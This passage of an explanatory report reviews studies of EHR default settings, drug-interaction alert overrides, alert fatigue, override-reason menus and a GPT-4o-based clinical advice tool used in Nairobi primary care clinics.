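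A later trial did ask patients how they felt. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee to usual care or default referrals. Doctors had 48 hours to opt out, and the message asked them for a reason if they did. A nurse then phoned the patient to offer a visit. Of the 296 patients at the default clinics:

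- doctors let the referral stand for 265
- 166 of those patients agreed to a visit
- 130 patients, or 43.9 per cent, completed one within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3 per cent under usual care

Quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups, but only 78 patients completed a follow-up survey at 24 weeks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 at the default clinics received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 at the other clinics, an exploratory result that was only borderline significant. The default came with a nurse's phone call and a request for a reason, so the trial also can't show how much the default achieved by itself.

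### Tests that start out ticked

At Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania, doctors order transfusions through an order set, a form that groups orders doctors often place together. Doctors who wanted a follow-up blood test had to select it on the form. In *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets drive ordering*, Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2015) studied what happened when the hospital preselected the test.

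For platelet transfusions, doctors ordered the follow-up count 7.0 per cent of the time when the box was empty by default and 59.4 per cent when it was ticked by default. About three months later the hospital went back to an empty box, and the rate fell to 7.5 per cent. For red cell transfusions, the ordering rate for the equivalent test rose from 8.3 to 57.5 per cent, and the hospital kept the new default. A background trend is unlikely to explain the platelet result, since it would have had to appear and disappear on the dates when the hospital changed the form.

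The increase in total testing may have been smaller, however, because Olson and colleagues counted only tests that doctors ordered within five minutes of the transfusion. If a doctor used to order the count an hour later, the new form would seem to have added a test when it had only changed the timing.

Preselection can add both useful and needless tests. In a case study from the Center for Advanced Hindsight, medical residents ordered more unnecessary items when everything was preselected, and left out more of what patients needed when nothing was. In *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013) asked 72 clinicians to write admission orders for six fictitious children, using forms with no tests ticked, all tests ticked, or only the tests that paediatric experts recommended. Ticking everything added more than $70 to the cost of an admission. Ticking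 only the recommended tests led clinicians to order more of those tests than they did from an empty form, without significantly changing the total number ordered.

### What clinicians enter in a blank field

A hospital can also replace a default with an active choice, where the clinician has to enter or select something to continue. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) studied an emergency department that removed its 20-tablet opioid default in January 2014 without notifying clinicians. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50.0 to 22.8 per cent, and the median fell from 20 tablets to 15. Nearly all of the shift was towards smaller prescriptions. The share for fewer than 20 tablets rose by 25.5 percentage points, and the share for more than 20 rose by 1.7.

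Santistevan and colleagues describe a wider spread of quantities after the change and suggest that doctors may have been matching the number of tablets to the patient's pain. The evidence for this is weak. Fewer prescriptions were concentrated at 20 tablets, but the middle half ran from 10 to 20 both before and after. The researchers did not look at pain scores or diagnoses, and they acknowledge that each doctor may have replaced the hospital's default with a personal one. The department also wrote about 30 per cent fewer opioid prescriptions per discharged patient after the change, so the patients who still received opioids may have been in more pain than those who received them before.

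The spread also widened in the Memphis emergency department where Lord and colleagues found 15 per cent fewer tablets per prescription. The average fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, while the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 6.4 to 7.5. Staff groups responded very differently:

| Change in tablets per prescription | Emergency medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Attendings (senior doctors) | −4.87 | −5.34 |
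| Residents (doctors in training) | −5.11 | −0.27, not significant |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.25 | −0.17, not significant |

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because emergency residents changed as much as their seniors. Lord and colleagues suspect the old default still influenced surgical residents and assistants, since surgical attendings treated similar patients and did cut back. But feedback also varied by role during the study, and the study had no comparison department.

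If the old default in Memphis still influenced doctors after it was removed, the result differed from Hershey's, where the extra platelet counts stopped once the box was empty again. A doctor can leave a checkbox empty and carry on, but has to enter a number in a blank quantity field, and the easiest number to think of may be the old default.

Active choice can work for yes-or-no decisions too. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviews studies of prompts that asked clinicians to accept or cancel an order for a test or vaccine the patient was due. Compared with other clinics, orders rose by about 12 percentage points for colonoscopies and mammograms and by 6.6 points for flu vaccines. The prompts made clinicians consider the order but did not accept it for them.

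### Comparing the two kinds of default on one scale

A 23-point rise in generic prescribing can't be compared directly with a fall of two tablets in the average opioid prescription, because one is a change in the share of decisions and the other is a change in quantity. It is fairer to compare changes in the share of decisions that match the default, but the starting point limits how far that share can rise. If 75 per cent of decisions already match the default, it can add at most 25 points. The last column of the table therefore divides the observed rise by the largest possible one. For generics, this is (98.4 − 75.3) ÷ (100 − 75.3), or 94 per cent.

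The table includes *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, which examines a change in the default supply of cholesterol-lowering statins from 30 days to 90. The table also includes two of the opioid changes, at Michigan and Pennsylvania.

| Default | Decisions matching it without the default | Decisions matching it with the default | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
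| Generic drug | 75.3% | 98.4% | 94% |
| 90-day statin supply | 70.7% | 91.7% | 72% |
| Platelet count after transfusion | 7.0% | 59.4% | 56% |
| Blood test after red cell transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% | 54% |
| 12 opioid doses, Michigan | 1.43% | 44.26% | 43% |
| 20 opioid tablets, Santistevan and colleagues | 22.8% | 50.0% | 35% |
| 10 opioid tablets, Pennsylvania | 20.6% | 43.3% | 29% |

The yes-or-no defaults still rank above the opioid quantity defaults, but the gap is smaller than in the averages because quantity defaults change many prescriptions slightly. A prescription that goes from 12 tablets to 10 counts as a full success in this table but barely affects the mean.

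These are raw figures, mostly from studies without a comparison group, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Published studies may also be unrepresentative, because hospitals that changed a default and saw no effect may not have written it up. In *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, all nine default changes improved the outcomes that researchers measured.

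### Preference, number of options, effort and trust

Of four possible explanations for the variation, only the first, the strength of clinicians' prior preferences, has good support from a comparison within a study. Doctors in one Pennsylvania health system used the same checkbox to opt out of generics for Synthroid as for other drugs, but they opted out about ten times as often for Synthroid, whose generic they had a reason to avoid. Some of this preference may have come from patients who were doing well on Synthroid and asked to stay on it. The earlier Pennsylvania study provides weaker evidence. Its search default had no significant effect on prescriptions for certain stomach-acid drugs, and Wang and Groene report that the researchers suggested patients already had favourites because pharmacies sell these drugs over the counter. But the confidence intervals for the different drug types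 overlap, so the default's effect may not have differed between them.

The evidence on whether the number of available values matters comes only from comparisons across studies. The statin default presets a quantity, yet it had much the same effect as a yes-or-no default, perhaps because doctors usually choose between 30 and 90 days. A doctor who thinks 10 opioid tablets is slightly too few can type 12 or 15, while a doctor with a mild objection to 90 days of statins has fewer obvious alternatives. But doctors probably also care less about the length of a statin prescription than about the size of an opioid one, which could explain the same difference. A hospital could test whether the number of options matters by keeping a 10-tablet default and randomising whether the form offers three quantity buttons or a field where doctors can type any number.

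Effort helps explain why defaults work at all, but there is little evidence that it explains why some work better than others. At Hershey, it took one click to add the platelet count under one default and one click to remove it under the other, and switching between the two changed the ordering rate by 52 points. Nobody there tested whether requiring three clicks would have made the default stronger. *Changing Electronic Formats Is Associated With Changes in Number of Laboratory Tests* reports that making a test slightly less convenient to order led to a dramatic fall in its use. That study did compare different levels of effort, but the effort was in placing an order rather than in leaving a default.

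The evidence for trust also comes from comparing studies. Wang and Groene argue that telling people about a default may strengthen it by making its source seem credible, and they note that two successful hospital projects briefed doctors beforehand. Yet the opioid default in Montoy's trial worked without any announcement. The experiment by Probst and colleagues can't isolate the effect of trust either, because the expert form preselected different tests from the other forms. To test trust directly, researchers would have to show everyone the same ticked boxes and vary only whether they say the choices came from the hospital's specialists or the software company.

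The Hershey reversal suggests that a default can strongly affect what doctors order even when some clinicians object to it. The hospital unticked the platelet count because clinicians feared that extra blood draws through central lines (tubes into a large vein) would cause infections. Until then, doctors had left the test selected for more than half of platelet transfusions. But the clinicians who objected may not have been the ones filling in the form, since trainees entered most orders for blood products.

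## How often are alerts overridden, and how often rightly?

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

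Verdicts on those overrides vary far more. The share that reviewers judged inappropriate ran from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent.

### Why some hospitals report 60 per cent and others 95

Large single datasets often give higher override rates than the pooled figure. The rate was 91 per cent across ten American sites, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 95.2 per cent at two Riyadh hospitals. Part of the gap probably comes from the averaging, because when studies differ this much, the usual methods give a small study nearly as much weight as a large one. If clinicians override 60 per cent of 1,000 alerts at a small clinic and 95 per cent of 99,000 at a large hospital, the average of the two rates is 77.5 per cent, although clinicians overrode almost 95 per cent of all alerts.

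The override rate also depends on which alerts researchers count. In the Boston practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the software sorted drug interactions into three levels. Prescribers had to stop one of the drugs to get past a level 1 alert. They could override a level 2 alert by choosing a reason, and they saw level 3 alerts only as passive messages. Counting level 1 alerts lowers the reported override rate, because nobody can override them.

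Repeated alerts tend to raise the override rate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* found that nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts in the New York clinics it studied were repeats for the same patient within the same year. Suppose a patient has long been stable on two interacting drugs, and the refills trigger nine alerts, all of which the doctor overrides. Another patient's new prescription triggers one alert, which the doctor heeds. The override rate is 90 per cent if researchers count alerts and 50 per cent if they count patients.

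Logs also record clicks, which don't always match what the clinician did. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the medical-record software at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where one order could generate as many as 21 alerts. Several could appear in the same window, and a single click on "Override" dismissed them all. If a doctor clicked "Erase Order" and then entered the same order again, the software counted the alert as accepted. It counted an alert as overridden even when the doctor then stopped the other drug, which also removes the danger.

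Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching people work. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and found that they overrode 69 per cent of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). That is lower than most log-based figures, but people may read alerts more carefully when they are being observed.

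### A thousand alerts, fifty worth heeding

Even an accurately counted override rate is a poor measure of how well clinicians respond to alerts. Suppose the software displays 1,000 alerts, and the clinician should change the order in response to 50 of them. A perfect clinician heeds those 50 and overrides the other 950, a rate of 95 per cent. A clinician who dismisses every alert unread has a rate of 100 per cent. The table adds one clinician who heeds 50 alerts at random and another who is overcautious.

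| Clinician | Override rate | Inappropriate overrides | Needless changes to orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeds exactly the right 50 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides everything unread | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Heeds 50 at random | 95% | 47.5 on average | 47.5 on average |
| Heeds 200, including the right 50 | 80% | 0 | 150 |

The perfect clinician and the one who overrides alerts at random have the same override rate. Checking whether overrides were appropriate helps less than one might expect, because a reviewer would judge 95 per cent of the inattentive clinician's 1,000 overrides appropriate.

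A better measure is the share of the 50 important alerts that each clinician heeded. This is 100 per cent for the perfect and overcautious clinicians, 5 per cent for the random one and zero for the inattentive one. To calculate it, researchers would have to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, but most chart reviews start from the overrides. The override rate becomes more informative as alerts become more accurate. If 400 of the 1,000 alerts were important, the perfect clinician would override 60 per cent and the inattentive one would still override all of them.

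An alert that is right only one time in 20 may still be worth showing. At ten seconds each, 1,000 alerts take just under three hours to read. That time is easy to justify if the 50 correct alerts prevent a cardiac arrest, but harder to justify if they prevent mild nausea. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* quotes a clinician interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston as saying, "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

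### What reviewers concluded from the charts

The Boston practices had spent years removing low-value drug-interaction alerts, but their prescribers still overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts (60.2 per cent) between 2009 and 2011. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, by Sarah Slight and colleagues, reviewed eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 158 of the 496 (32 per cent) inappropriate. The most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure, damage to the heart, and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that some antidepressants can cause when combined with other drugs.

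That share is probably too high for prescribers in general, because people who override nearly everything will override more of the good alerts. The researchers also judged overrides largely by drug pair. They usually counted an override as inappropriate if the combination carried a danger on their list, without weighing the patient's circumstances.

But many of the overrides that passed this first check had no follow-up. The researchers checked the records for the 338 appropriate overrides and found that prescribers had taken the intended action, such as adjusting a dose, in 214. Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the 338, but monitoring was recorded in only 43 of those cases. Overall, 43 per cent of the 496 overrides were both judged appropriate and properly followed up.

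*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. The results vary almost as much within each type of alert as between types.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
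| Drug risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Much of this range may come from the reviewers' criteria. The 23 studies include Slight's and one by Nanji and colleagues. The two share an author, Nanji, cover the same three years and report that prescribers overrode about 60 per cent of interaction alerts, so they probably drew on largely the same records. Yet Poly and colleagues list 68.2 per cent of the interaction overrides as appropriate in Slight's study and only 12 per cent in Nanji's. Different samples could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

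Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But two pharmacists applying the same written criteria should agree, and their agreement doesn't show that another hospital's criteria would lead to the same verdicts. The review also appears to contain at least one error. One of its tables gives Slight's override rate as 53.4 per cent, but in the original paper that figure is the share of sampled overrides that came from the ten most common types of interaction.

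The lowest estimate of inappropriate overrides comes from Belgium. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) studied 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at University Hospitals Leuven. Doctors overrode 88.2 per cent of them, even though each override required a typed reason and a password. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw a need to advise the doctor in 453 (3.2 per cent).

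Half of the Leuven alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software checked for interacting drugs within seven days before or after each new prescription, so switching a patient from one blood thinner to another triggered an alert even though the patient would never take both. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides involving the newer blood thinners and found 88 in which both drugs were active. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

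Multiplying the override rate by the share of inappropriate overrides gives a rough count of wrongly dismissed alerts:

- Boston: 0.602 × 0.319, or about 19 per 100 alerts.
- Leuven: 0.882 × 0.032, or about 3 per 100 alerts.

Leuven has a much higher override rate than Boston but far fewer wrongly dismissed alerts. The comparison is unfair to Boston because Slight's figure comes from those who overrode alerts most often. The Leuven pharmacists also asked the narrower question of whether the case called for their advice.

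### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for injuries caused by drugs, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. Adrian Wong and colleagues conducted three of the five in intensive care, where patients take many drugs and staff monitor them closely.

PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an early study in this series, which examined more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The great majority of the overrides were appropriate. The researchers identified seven injuries, which were more likely when a clinician wrongly overrode the alert. In a later study, from July 2016 to April 2017, possible or definite injuries were about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

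High-dose alerts showed a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) again covered intensive care patients. According to Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 93 per cent of the dose alerts, 88.8 per cent of those overrides were appropriate, and injuries were more common after the inappropriate ones.

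These comparisons probably overstate how much harm clinicians would prevent by heeding the alerts. Reviewers often call an override inappropriate because the patient was already at high risk, and high-risk patients are more likely to come to harm whether or not the doctor overrides the alert.

The 2016–17 study also shows that the share of overrides judged appropriate can be misleading. Poly and colleagues report that clinicians overrode only 2.3 per cent of the alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, and reviewers judged 14.3 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 91.9 per cent of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 82 per cent of those overrides appropriate. If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 2 in every 100 alerts for older patients and about 17 in every 100 interaction alerts, even though a much larger share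 of the interaction overrides was appropriate.

Trials have not established that interaction alerts prevent injuries. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight studies with comparison groups, seven of them randomised trials, covering 43,413 patients. Alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, with an odds ratio of 2.08 and an interval from 1.01 to 4.27. The odds ratio for the adverse interactions the alerts were meant to prevent was 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the alerts might have prevented a substantial share of these interactions or none.

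### Tired clinicians or inaccurate alerts?

Researchers disagree about why clinicians override so many alerts. Many blame alert fatigue, while others blame poor specificity, meaning that the software raises alerts about too many orders that need no change. The two explanations are easy to confuse because irrelevant alerts are thought to cause the fatigue.

The two explanations have different implications for the 50 important alerts in the example. If poor specificity is the whole problem, clinicians dismiss the 950 irrelevant alerts and heed the 50, so removing the 950 would save time but wouldn't change any prescriptions. If fatigue is the problem, clinicians miss some of the 50 because of the 950, and they would catch more if the hospital removed the 950.

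The Leuven results are good evidence that the alerts had poor specificity. The pharmacists agreed with nearly all the overrides, and in a survey of 173 of the hospital's doctors, the main reasons for overriding were that the interaction was clinically irrelevant or no longer present. Most of the doctors still found the system at least moderately useful, but they disagreed about which alerts to remove. Of those who answered, 36 per cent named the blood-thinner warning among the least useful alerts and 31 per cent named it among the most useful.

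The Boston results are harder to explain by specificity alone, because prescribers there overrode dangerous combinations in a system that had already removed many weak alerts. They also fit poorly with the fatigue explanation. The 1,718 prescribers at those practices averaged about 14 interaction alerts each over three years (24,849 in total), or roughly five a year. Prescribers also saw alerts about allergies, kidney function and duplicate drugs, and some saw many more than the average, but five interaction alerts a year is few. The least-effort account fits better here because it doesn't depend on how many alerts a clinician has already seen.

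Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested two possible causes of fatigue in their study of the New York clinics. The first was cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort through in the time available, and the second was desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to an alert as it becomes familiar. They analysed 112 clinicians' responses to drug alerts and to reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

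The results for reminders partly supported the overload explanation. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled made no significant difference. Clinicians who saw more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which would not be expected if they were overloaded by messages in general.

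Much of the 30 per cent drop could come from limited time rather than fatigue. Clinicians in the study received about 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only one per visit, she accepts 1 in 3.2, or 31 per cent. With one more reminder, she accepts 1 in 4.2, or 24 per cent, a relative drop of about a quarter, even if she is no more tired. The study compared different clinicians instead of randomising how many reminders each saw, so differences between their patients may also matter.

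Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no pattern of declining acceptance that would suggest desensitisation. However, they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Clinicians may tire of requests to recruit for research faster than they tire of reminders about a patient's own care.

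Clinicians in New York accepted fewer than 1 per cent of drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further as alerts increased. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but the rates were only 0.9 and 0.2 per cent. Rates this low may also reflect a stage beyond fatigue, in which clinicians disregard alerts without being tired by them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that staff didn't rely on the alerts in their record software, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Surveys of alert fatigue might miss the problem among such clinicians.

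### Severity tiers and removing alerts

Software can draw attention to serious alerts by tiering, which means displaying alerts differently according to severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, analysed hospital records and found higher compliance where the software used tiers. But tiers often differ in more than appearance. In a system like Boston's, the top tier blocks the order, so clinicians have to comply with those alerts, and the overall compliance rate rises even if nobody reads alerts more carefully.

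An alert's severity may matter less outside hospital. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. They were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before. The least-effort account predicts this, because stopping an established drug usually takes more work than choosing a different new one. But a clinician with good judgement would also override the alert if the patient had been taking both drugs without trouble.

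The most direct test of the fatigue explanation is to remove weak alerts, as Johns Hopkins Bayview did in January 2014, when it stopped displaying drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 per cent, but acceptance rose only from 5.3 to 7.4 per cent.

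To see how clinicians responded to each type of alert, the researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, possibly without clinicians paying more attention. The data from before the change don't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. Suppose that the earlier period had the same number of severe alerts and that clinicians accepted 3.9 per cent of them then too. The other 14,756 alerts would have been intermediate, and clinicians would have accepted 223 of them, or 1.5 per cent. Removing these intermediate alerts would raise the overall acceptance rate to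 3.9 per cent even if clinicians behaved as before.

Allergy and duplicate alerts are a better test of whether fewer interruptions restore clinicians' attention, since the hospital left those rules alone. If they did, acceptance of these alerts should have risen, but it fell for allergies and stayed the same for duplicates. The comparison isn't perfect, because some orders that used to trigger several alerts now triggered only one and so entered the table. Also, 16 per cent of orders still triggered an alert, which may be too many for attention to recover. Even so, the hospital spared its clinicians many interruptions, which is a benefit in itself, with no sign that they paid less attention to duplicates.

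Bayview removed a whole category of alerts at once, whereas Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed alerts individually in a programme called Clickbusters. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes its ten-step process. Staff checked each alert's performance and the clinical evidence behind it, discussed possible improvements with the people affected, and tried out changes in a test version of the record software. One alert they reviewed was meant to stop doctors from ordering live vaccines for patients with weakened immune systems. Few hospitals would want to drop that warning, but they might well want to stop it from appearing for the wrong patients. Reviews like this could correct an error like Leuven's 14-day window without losing the warning in the 88 cases where it was right, although they take far more staff time than changing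 one threshold.

### Warnings from a language model in Nairobi

A language model can read the clinician's notes as well as the drug list, so its warnings could in principle fit the patient better than a fixed rule's. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a language-model tool called AI Consult into its record software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use across 39,849 visits. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

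When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour. Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged. In prescribing-software terms, red is a soft stop without a reason field.

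Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, the model ran in the background without displaying anything. The researchers could see how often clinicians corrected a problem without a warning, which an ordinary override rate doesn't measure. Their main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last assessment of at least one part of the visit was still red.

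At first the warnings made little difference, and both groups left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left visits in red compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent and not statistically significant. Coaching and feedback probably account for part of the later improvement, but the faster software and a month of practice may also have contributed. The raters saw only the written record,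 so a clinician who had learned what kind of note the model marked green might have improved on both measures without treating patients very differently.

The red warnings were much more accurate than those in the 1,000-alert example. When the final treatment assessment was red, the physicians found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits, compared with 34 per cent when it was green. These figures are approximate because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

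Following a language model's advice can also be a mistake. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from mid-2024, when Penda's clinicians had to press a button to get the model's advice. The advice matched local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8 per cent), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate of harmful advice were 7.8 per cent, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

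In a 2025 follow-up trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher).

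The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, perhaps because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients to the AI Consult group and 24 to the comparison group. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

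An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The override rate is 23 per cent if only complete disregard counts as an override, and 80.5 per cent if partial compliance counts too. The higher rate is almost exactly the pooled figure for drug-interaction alerts.

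Unlike the Leuven pharmacists, the Nairobi panel mostly disagreed with the clinicians. It considered their decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases in which clinicians did not fully follow the advice, the clinicians would still have been wrong in about 65 per cent of those 805 cases.

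## What do clinicians enter when asked for a reason?

Reviewers who judge an override have to work out from the patient's record why the clinician dismissed the alert. Many EHRs ask clinicians for a reason at the time, but most of the answers are too general to explain the decision, and some have nothing to do with the alert.

Hospitals don't collect reasons only to understand decisions. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list four common purposes:

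- documenting that the prescriber knew about the danger
- informing colleagues, such as the pharmacist
- influencing the prescriber, by making her justify the override
- collecting data for improving the alerts

The evidence is most encouraging for the last purpose, provided that somebody reads what clinicians type.

### 4.2 million overrides in Riyadh

At the two Riyadh hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2 per cent of alerts, every alert was a soft stop that doctors could override only by choosing a reason from a drop-down menu. The software then offered a text box. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counts what doctors entered for all 4,231,743 overrides between June 2015 and December 2017.

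| Entry | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| "Physician addressed" | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Six other menu options | 102,244 | 2.4% |
| Typed entries | 13,461 | 0.3% |

Doctors could meet the requirement without giving a reason, because "No overridden reason selected" was one of the options. "Physician approved override" adds very little, since the log already shows that a physician overrode the alert. These two entries account for 81 per cent of the total.

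The menu's design is at least as responsible as the doctors' choices. None of its eleven options gives a medical reason, and most record only who made the decision or that somebody looked at the problem. A doctor who overrode an alert because the patient had taken both drugs safely for years could record that reason only by typing it.

About four in five overrides concerned duplicate drugs, and some of those alerts flagged legitimate prescriptions. A doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, might combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate alerts. The menu of override reasons had no entry for this. Inpatient doctors saw about 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, so a doctor who explained each override properly would have written about three explanations per drug.

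Some of the reasons doctors entered cannot have matched their alerts. Doctors chose "Physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so they entered it for other kinds of alert at least 19,510 times. The true number is probably much higher, because doctors must have chosen other reasons for many of the interaction alerts.

Clinicians typed an entry for only about two in every 1,000 overrides, and 9,158 of those entries (68 per cent) were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Roughly one override in 1,000 had a typed explanation that made sense. In one, the doctor explained that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times and so had received all the prescriptions that day.

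Doctors who entered an uninformative reason had usually still made a good decision. Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 244 (79 per cent) appropriate. Their sample included roughly equal numbers of most alert types, including rare ones, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87 per cent. Allergy alerts were the exception, as the pharmacists judged 35 of 74 overrides inappropriate. An explanation would have been more useful for these alerts, but the only allergy entry on the menu was "Pharmacist reviewed allergy".

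The researchers recommend removing "No overridden reason selected" and tailoring the list to each type of alert. Removing the option would probably achieve little by itself. If doctors choose whatever takes the least effort, most of those who used it would switch to "Physician approved override", and the hospitals' records would be complete but no more informative.

Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, where doctors overrode 92 per cent and mostly gave clinical reasons. In 33 per cent of overrides, they said they would monitor the patient; in 27 per cent, that they would adjust the dose; and in 26 per cent, that the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason in only 13 per cent. The Medina doctors seem more thoughtful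 than the Riyadh ones, perhaps mainly because the options were worded differently.

### Ten American sites and 177 reasons

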